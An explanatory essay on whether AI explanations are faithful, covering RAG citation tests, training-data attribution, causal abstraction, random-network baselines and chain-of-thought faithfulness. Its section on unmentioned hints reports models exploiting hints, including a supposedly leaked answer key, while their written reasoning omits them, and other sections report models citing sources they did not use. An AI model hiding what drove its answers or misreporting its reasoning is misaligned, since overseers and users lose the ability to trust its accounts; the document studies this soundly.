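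In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still available.

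When the passages were relevant but previously uncited, the citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model never cited those passages for those claims without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents released in 2025, which other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers. Two were about as easy to mislead as the original. The third, R-Search, was slightly worse on the web questions, at 6%. Khan and Bhuyan had little reason to expect an improvement, because none of the rewards depended on citing the right passage. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller one.

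Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful. But they acknowledge that the model could instead be following its instructions, since the altered passage does contain words from the claim. Their test is good evidence that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show whether the original answer came from the article about Ledger or from memory.

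### Changing the facts in the passages

A more direct test is to change the fact in the passages. If someone replaces "three points" with "two points" in every passage and the lender's chatbot still answers "three", the number must have come from somewhere else.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed dates and other numbers in the passages given to models. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model repeated the false date and cited them. The answer was wrong, but the citation was faithful. When the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952, the model still gave the true date, 1977, and cited three of the passages.

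| Model | Claims that kept the original value |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four largest of the six models tested attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, a rate similar to that for claims that followed the passages.

These percentages depend on how plausible the false values were. With dates only two to five years from the truth, the figure for the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 8.5%, and with dates more than a century away it rose to 17.6%. A model that rejects an absurd date may still rely on the passages when their dates are plausible. The researchers also found that their first version of the test had changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer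 Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved some of the rates.

A model can learn a fact in training and still answer from a passage that contradicts it. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. The largest model sometimes reported both values. Asked when the series *Jersey Shore* ended, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates looked wrong. A reader learns more about the answer's origin from this kind of response than from a citation alone.

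Abbas and colleagues also tried an automatic checker that estimates whether a passage supports a claim. It could not distinguish between claims made from memory and claims based on the passages. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it remembers. That would explain failures on ordinary passages, but the altered passages in their test contradicted the remembered values. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so this result mainly shows that the checker was bad at detecting a changed date.

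Neither Khan and Bhuyan nor Abbas and colleagues tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so their figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

### How one model decides to add a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that decide whether to cite. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to start a citation.

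Activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was the same in both runs. This suggests that these activations encoded the fact that the name also appeared in the document. Activations at the answer itself were not among the most influential. A 20% boost to the components that promoted citing restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, and it hardly affected the answers.

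So name matching can apparently partly determine whether the model cites a source, through a process at least somewhat separate from the one that produces the answer. But Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not say how much the two processes overlap.

Developers may be able to train models to describe more accurately what they relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that one model improved at this after researchers changed its inputs, compared its answers, and trained it on the results.

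### Matching an answer to the training data

If a claim came from a model's memory, its source is in the training data. The simplest way to look for that source is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published their training data. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

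The tool takes a finished answer and

1. finds every stretch of text that also occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match
2. keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each
4. merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents
5. ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer, using BM25.

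Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, and it takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

For instance, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found web pages with the same wording, and a user could open one to judge whether it was reliable. But the tool searches only after the model has answered, so unlike the passages in RAG, the documents it displays were not in the prompt. Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

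A match may have nothing to do with how the model produced the text. After a model used the calculation 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210 to solve a competition problem, the tool found the same calculation in the training data. The model may have remembered it or worked it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data may well contain "36 + 59 = 95", but the model worked that answer out.

Models can complete a text word for word even when it was not in their training data. One example in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) is a list of the letters A to J, which a model continues with K, L, M and so on. To replicate the finding, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised and trained another model on data without exact copies of them.

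The search can also miss a real source if the model has reworded it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a piece of code first after someone renamed the variables, because each new name interrupted the match. The search matches wording instead of facts. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a biography of the singer Celine Dion yields the match "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which joins the end of a statement about her birthplace to the start of one about her career.

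### Estimating the influence of a training example

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight during training. Koh and Liang (2017) used them in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* to find the training examples most responsible for a prediction.

Training looks for the parameters θ* that make the average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. If one example x receives a small extra weight ε, the best parameters shift at the rate

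dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

Here ∇L(x, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on x, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Because of the minus sign, the parameters move towards fitting x better. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves. In directions where it curves steeply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the average loss on the other examples, so the shift is small.

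To find the effect on an output, researchers multiply this shift by the gradient of a quantity f, such as the logarithm of the probability of an answer:

influence of x on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

A positive score means that giving x more weight would make the answer more likely.

A small example is a model with one parameter, θ, which it outputs as every prediction. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is their average, 5, and H is 1. For the number 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, so θ rises at a rate of 4 as the weight on 9 increases. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, and the formula predicts that θ will fall to 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate is poor because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 100 copies of each number, the estimate for removing a single 9 would be off by less than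 0.0001.

Large language models require further approximations:

- **The size of H.** For 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A method called EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, makes the calculation manageable, partly by treating a network's layers as independent.
- **Unfinished training.** The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them, so H may have no inverse. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, researchers replace it with G + λI, where G is a related measure of curvature that is never negative and λ is a positive number that guarantees an inverse.

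The second replacement changes what the score means. Bae and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the score then roughly estimates the effect of adjusting the trained model to give x more or less weight, while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training data close to what they are now. This is different from the effect of training a new model without x.

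### Different documents for facts and for methods

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and simple mathematical ones. For each model, they took 40 questions of each kind and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's written answers.

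The factual questions included the height of the world's tallest mountain. The mathematical ones included calculating (7 − 4) × 7 and finding the slope of a line between two points, and the models wrote out their working. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer.

| Questions | Answer found, smaller model | Answer found, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
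| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

Answers missing from the 5 million documents don't fully explain this. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

The influential documents often showed how to solve the type of problem in the question. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the method as a formula or as computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. The influential documents for different factual questions mostly overlapped little, and individual documents usually had more influence on those answers.

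Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents rather than retrieving these answers from a few. The evidence supports this for the kinds of problem they tested, but with some reservations. They examined only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents with a large influence, though they explain why they think this is unlikely. They also held the models' attention fixed and ignored later training. The scores are for the working that the models wrote out, which may differ from how they calculated.

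Even when an answer is a fact, the document that most influenced it may not state that fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) traced the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its influence method was best at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, but BM25 was better at finding passages that contained the relevant facts. The two kinds of result became more alike as models grew and trained on more data.

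Other comparisons reach different conclusions about which methods work best. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. For instance, a company accused of copying an author's work might report only results from a method that gave that work a low score.

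### Origin, selection and combination

People may want to know where a claim came from, why the model made that claim and not another, or how it combined several pieces of information. The displays differ in how much they help answer these questions.

| Display | Where the claim came from | Why the model chose it | How the model combined information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Names a possible source, which the model may not have used | Not shown | Not shown, even if it names several sources |
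| Test with altered passages | Whether the answer follows a passage | Whether the passage or memory prevails when they conflict | Which passages matter, but not the steps between them |
| Text match | Where the same words occur in the training data | Not shown | Not shown |
| Influence score | Which training documents make the answer more likely, by estimate | How training favoured the answer, but not how the question led to it | Not shown |

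Suppose the lender's retriever finds two versions of its policy, an old one that deducts three points for a missed payment and a new one that deducts two. The chatbot answers "three" and cites the old version. The citation is correct and may be faithful, and the log shows why the retriever supplied both documents, but neither the citation nor the log explains why the model followed the old version.

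Citations leave more unexplained when an answer combines sources. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both as American and cited exactly the two documents it should have. Researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. Some of those changes may have been trivial, but the two citations did not identify everything that affected the output. They also could not show whether the model had compared the two nationalities or guessed "yes".

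A reader who only wants to check a claim doesn't need to know how the model combined its information. Anyone who doubts the date given for the Space Needle can open the source and read it in context. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from sources that influenced it. A supporting source need not be in the training data, so this reader doesn't strictly need to know where the model got the claim, as long as the source is reliable and supports it.

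This is a good reply when a passage can settle the matter and the reader can understand it. It is less helpful to someone who has to correct a mistake. If the chatbot keeps saying "three points" after the lender has withdrawn the old policy, staff can find the error by reading the new one. But they still need to know whether the number came from a forgotten copy of the old policy, which they can delete, or from the model's weights, which they can't fix by editing a document.

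## Testing whether a system uses the knowledge it displays

If a system relies on the knowledge it displays, changing that knowledge should change the output in the way we would predict from the display. This test applies to a rule on a screen, a cited passage, a belief researchers attribute to a network, and an argument a chatbot writes. The test follows from Woodward's view that an explanation shows what would happen under an intervention.

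When an auditor changes the displayed knowledge, the output should change in the way the display predicts. Suppose an auditor reduces the lender's displayed penalty for a missed payment from three points to two. The refused applicant should now get her loan, but the program should still refuse someone with an income of €20,000 and one missed payment, who would have only two points. If it starts approving everyone instead, the rule affects the decisions, but not in the way the display predicts.

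### Changes from outside and changes inside

An auditor can, for example, delete a rule from a knowledge base or edit a passage in a chatbot's prompt without knowing how the system works. These tests can show that the rule or passage affects the output, but not the steps in between. A network's learned knowledge has no entry to delete, so researchers have to change the network's weights or activations. That can reveal intermediate steps, but researchers must first guess which internal state carries which piece of knowledge.

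Deleting parts one at a time can also give the wrong answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A tester who tried only this would conclude that neither unit matters. But setting either unit to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network responds to both.

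In real language models too, researchers have removed components that seemed important and found that the behaviour stayed the same because other components compensated. Similarly, if a lender's prompt contains two copies of its policy, deleting one may not change the output. Abbas and colleagues avoided this problem in their citation tests by altering the fact in every passage.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

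In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the test into a method for checking a network's intermediate calculations. Researchers write down an algorithm the network might be using, match each step to a place in the network, and check whether changing that place has the same effect as changing the step. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

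Their example is a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. Someone proposes that it first adds a and b, holds the result in a particular place, and then adds c. To test this:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It gives 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations in the place that supposedly holds a + b, which is now 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activations in that place with the recorded ones.

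If the proposal is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and give 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. One advantage over making up new activations is that the replacement comes from an ordinary run of the same network.

A probe couldn't show this, because it might find a + b in activations that the network never uses, and swapping those activations would leave the answer at 6.

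However, one successful swap doesn't prove the proposal. In this example, each number in the second run is 3 higher than in the first, so a place that held b + c would also produce 12. Changing the second run to 4, 5, 9 distinguishes the two possibilities.

| What the place really holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
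| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final total | 15 | 18 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs here make a million ordered pairs. Larger networks have far too many pairs to try, so researchers test a sample of them.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks that judged how two sentences were related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm they proposed compared matching phrases and combined the results step by step. A network based on the language model BERT, which answered 88% correctly, partly matched this algorithm, but a simpler network that answered 46% correctly did not.

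### Scoring a partial match

Researchers usually measure a partial match by interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats a score of 100% as a sign of perfect abstraction and lower scores as signs of approximate abstraction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the score as its measure of faithfulness.

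A network can give the right answer to every ordinary input without following the algorithm proposed to explain it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that was correct for all four combinations. The proposed algorithm had two intermediate steps. Each step's value could be swapped for 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of inputs, giving 32 possible swaps. The network's output differed from the algorithm's after six of them, so its score was 26/32, or 81.25%.

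How good a score like that is depends on how often the swaps should change the answer. Suppose a lender's program makes correct decisions, and the proposed algorithm gives the same decision before and after 80% of the swaps. Swapping activations that the program ignores would then score 80%, because the program's decision would never change, and that is the correct result for 80% of the swaps. A better test would include many swaps that should change the decision.

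### Swapping a state spread over several units

The loan network spreads the applicant's score over units A and B, whose activations add up to the score plus 40, so a researcher has to swap that sum. The refused applicant's activations are 4 and 39, so their sum is 43 and their difference (A − B) is −35. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and no missed payments has activations of 4 and 44, which add up to 48.

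The researcher gives the refused applicant the other person's score by changing the sum of her two units to 48 and keeping their difference at −35. This sets the units to 6.5 and 41.5. Because their sum exceeds 44, the network approves the loan, which matches the formula's result for a score of 8.

In this procedure, a map converts the activations into new quantities, the researcher swaps one of those quantities, and the reverse of the map converts the result back into activations. In a large network, researchers don't know the right map in advance, so they train one to make the score as high as possible. The map here is linear because it only adds and subtracts activations, though linear maps can also multiply them by fixed numbers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a general theory of such swaps that doesn't require a linear map.

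### A map that does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, if researchers allow any reversible map, almost any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of almost any network that performs the task.

Suppose a network has memorised the totals for all 1,000 combinations of a, b and c and never adds a to b. Its activations differ for each input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recognise the input 1, 2, 3 and convert the activations into "a + b = 3, a = 1, c = 3". If the researchers change the first entry to 9, the only input that fits is 1, 8, 3, so the reverse map produces the activations for that input. The network then looks up the total and gives 12.

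The network passes the test, but the addition of a and b happened in the map. Some swaps don't correspond to any input. For example, if a + b became 17 while a stayed at 1, b would have to be 16, which it isn't in any input. The map then has to produce other activations that lead to the right total.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues assumes that every output is reachable from each layer and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has enough suitably ordered units to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network performs the task correctly. They think these assumptions are reasonable for many real networks, though some can fail.

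The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so the researchers also tried to train such maps. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose a name.

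With a complex map, even models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they had not learned to complete the sentence. Researchers who saw only the score would have concluded that the models followed the algorithm.

In another task, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to detect whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the intermediate results. With complex maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were held.

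### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues discuss three ways to prevent a map from doing too much of the work.

One option is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only at the end. This seems more sensible than a perfect score for a random model. But a linear map could miss anything that a network represents non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps.

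A linear map can also compute the proposed step itself if that step is linear, as addition is. If the memorising network's activations were a, b and c, a linear map could convert them into a + b, a and c. Changing a + b from 3 to 9 would again turn the input into 1, 8, 3 and produce 12. Swaps that required b to be 16 would probably fail, so the score would be below 100%, but it could still be high enough to mislead someone.

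Another way to restrict maps is to weigh their accuracy against their complexity. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training, while one- and two-layer maps did so only later. The complexity needed for a good match may therefore be more informative about the model than the best score. However, nobody has found a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better score justifies, a problem that researchers also never settled for probes.

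The third is to require the map to work on new data. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. This requirement addresses the problem in the memorising example, because a map can't have memorised inputs that weren't in its training data. But the new data must differ from the training data in the right way, since the maps had worked on new sentences that used familiar names.

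### The dead salmon

Sutter and colleagues discovered the problem partly by testing networks that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of test for the whole field.

The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the task, because the researchers had tested very many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 out of 1,000 irrelevant places will look relevant.

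*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes, sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits and tests of causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights.

A probe can learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the activations of a random network, even though the network has learned nothing about opinions. The network processes a given word in the same way each time, so a review containing "excellent" produces different activations from one containing "awful", and the probe can learn to detect that difference. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't solve this problem, because the activations do contain the information.

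The paper's remedy is to test each explanation against stated alternatives. A simple alternative is that any network of the same design would have given the same result. To test it, researchers randomise the weights many times, apply the same method to each random version, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of random versions)

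If none of 100 random versions does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If ten do, p is 11/101, or about 0.11, which is weak evidence that training made a difference. Twenty random versions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, and they need no training.

The comparison changed the results of three probing experiments:

- **Film reviews.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random versions, though the later layers came closer.
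- **Parts of speech.** Probes on trained layers could identify nouns, verbs and so on, but only the middle layers did significantly better than random ones.
- **Places.** A probe tried to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a small language model's activations. It did fairly well (an R² of about 0.45) before the name had passed through any of the model's main layers. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly.

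The first result means that the probe's success wasn't good evidence that BERT had learned about opinions, though it may still have learned something about them. Other questions may need different comparisons. Randomising only some layers can show what those layers contribute, and using a partly trained model can show what later training added.

Doing better than a random network is a weak test. Passing it suggests that training produced something relevant, but training also produced the network that memorised every total. To rule out memorisation, researchers would have to name it as an alternative and find a swap or a new input for which the memorising network gives a different answer. The paper recommends that researchers say which alternatives their evidence has ruled out and report every explanation that remains.

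### Hints that models don't mention

When a model writes out reasoning before answering, people often read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can check part of that account by adding something to the question that affects the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and an answer that appeared to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

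In the other cases, the reasoning left out something that had affected the answer. For example, a reader might have found a detailed argument about chemistry without learning that the model had been told a professor's opinion. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length isn't a sign that an explanation is faithful. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more often but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

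Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. Each of 498 questions appeared once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, depending on the model. It acknowledged hints about unauthorised access 79% of the time, but hints about the model's own previous answers only 36% of the time.

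These percentages depend heavily on how the test is done. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests the scores differ because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the criteria for acknowledging a hint were broader. Even on the same 10,276 replies, one automatic judge classified 70% as acknowledging the hint, while a different procedure classified 83% that way.

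Some of the reasoning that didn't mention the hint may also have been accurate. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, but models sometimes change their answers after small changes in wording, so some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

Written reasoning seems to have become more informative. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. But people who see only the final answer may miss this information. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress acknowledgement of the hints. Another possible reason is that a short answer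 leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint.

### Changing the reasoning itself

The hint test detects causes the model left out, but it doesn't show whether the model used the steps it wrote down. Researchers can test this by changing a step. If they change "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 16", a model that relies on that step should change its final answer accordingly.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and models could still give the right answer. The models may not have relied on the written steps, or they may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. In the second case, the written reasoning would be incomplete, but the models might still have used the correct steps in the original version. Changing a fact that the model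 can't check for itself would help to distinguish these explanations.

The same paper reports an objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. Researchers do observe only the outputs in these tests. But if changing a step reliably changes the answer in the predicted way, the step has a causal effect on the answer, even if the test doesn't show which parts of the network are responsible.

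Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint or edits a step. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For instance, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments produced the answers.

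None of these tests helps when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Asking a model to explain its answer

People can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply isn't really an explanation. The model produces the reply the same way it produced the answer, by predicting text. It doesn't inspect the weights and activations that produced the answer, so it has no basis for describing them. Sarkar proposes calling such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

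Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases. This reply came from the same kind of process as the original answer and was no more reliable, although it seemed to confirm that answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 fits this argument. But Sarkar goes too far in saying that an accurate explanation is theoretically impossible if the model has no access to information about how it produced the answer. A model could have learned from its training data how similar models usually work, and so describe its own process correctly without inspecting it. The model may also have access to such information when the question and the explanation are in the same conversation, because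 attention lets it draw on activations from earlier in the text, and these may contain information about how it reached the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses that information.

Sarkar also contrasts self-explanations with links to web sources, which are supposed to be true explanations because they rely on something separate from the model. But as the citation tests showed, a model can cite a source it didn't use.

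Sarkar thinks self-explanations can still help people by giving them arguments to consider for and against an answer, and suggests that chatbots present them that way, with a warning that they don't describe how the model produced the answer. People can also use them to decide what to test. If a lender's chatbot attributes a refusal to a missed payment, someone can resubmit the application without the missed payment. An approval would support the explanation. Another refusal would show that removing the missed payment wasn't enough to change the decision, though it might still have counted against the applicant alongside something else.

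## What users, doctors and courts need from an explanation

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless to the person who receives it. A full and accurate list of a network's weights, for example, would not help the refused applicant. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that no explanation is good in every case, because what counts as good depends on who receives it, their goal and the circumstances. Zednik matched different questions to different people for similar reasons.

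Martens and colleagues describe a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning their picture of how something works. Fit alone isn't enough, because a lender could satisfy an applicant with a false explanation that matches what she already believes. Martens and colleagues also count unfaithful explanations as bad, such as telling an applicant that her employment record mattered when the lender's model never used it. So the recipient's needs can determine which question to answer and in how much detail, but not which answer is true.

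### Understanding as the aim

The philosopher Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes that the field aim for understanding. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet that requirement for a large neural network. But people can gain understanding from things that are partly false. A subway map distorts tunnel positions and the distances between stations, yet passengers can use it because it shows the right lines, stations and connections.

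A simplified model of a network can work the same way. Páez says it should match the network closely enough, come with information about where it fails, and be understandable to its intended users.

But an explanation can satisfy a user without being good enough. Páez argues that understanding a decision requires some grasp of the system behind it. Similarly, someone who knows only that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. Páez also criticizes "functional" understanding, which comes from changing a system's inputs and watching its outputs. Patterns that held in past data may not hold in future, and anyone investigating a harmful decision needs to know why the system made it.

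Páez goes too far in calling true causal explanations of a network's decisions impossible in principle. The experiments on the Dallas prompt identified at least one real cause of the model's answer, though they left most of the mechanism unexplained.

A more serious problem for the account is that explanations can make people feel they understand a system when they do not, as Martens and colleagues warn. Páez concedes that simplified models can give "false assurances of comprehensibility". His own view suggests that researchers can check people's understanding by asking them what the system would do in a new case, instead of asking whether they understand it.

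*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested explanations that show how much each input contributed to an output. It found that more correct explanations did not necessarily make people better at predicting what the model would do. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that predicting a model's output is also different from judging whether that output is right.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

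*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model calculated the price by adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

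Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. With one exception, they chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, so that differences in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that was not shown a model. After ten practice apartments, each person in the other groups saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model valued it at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom.

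As expected, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though they would have done better, on average, by accepting them. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a model's workings stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who couldn't.

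| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing the workings make people worse at correcting the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

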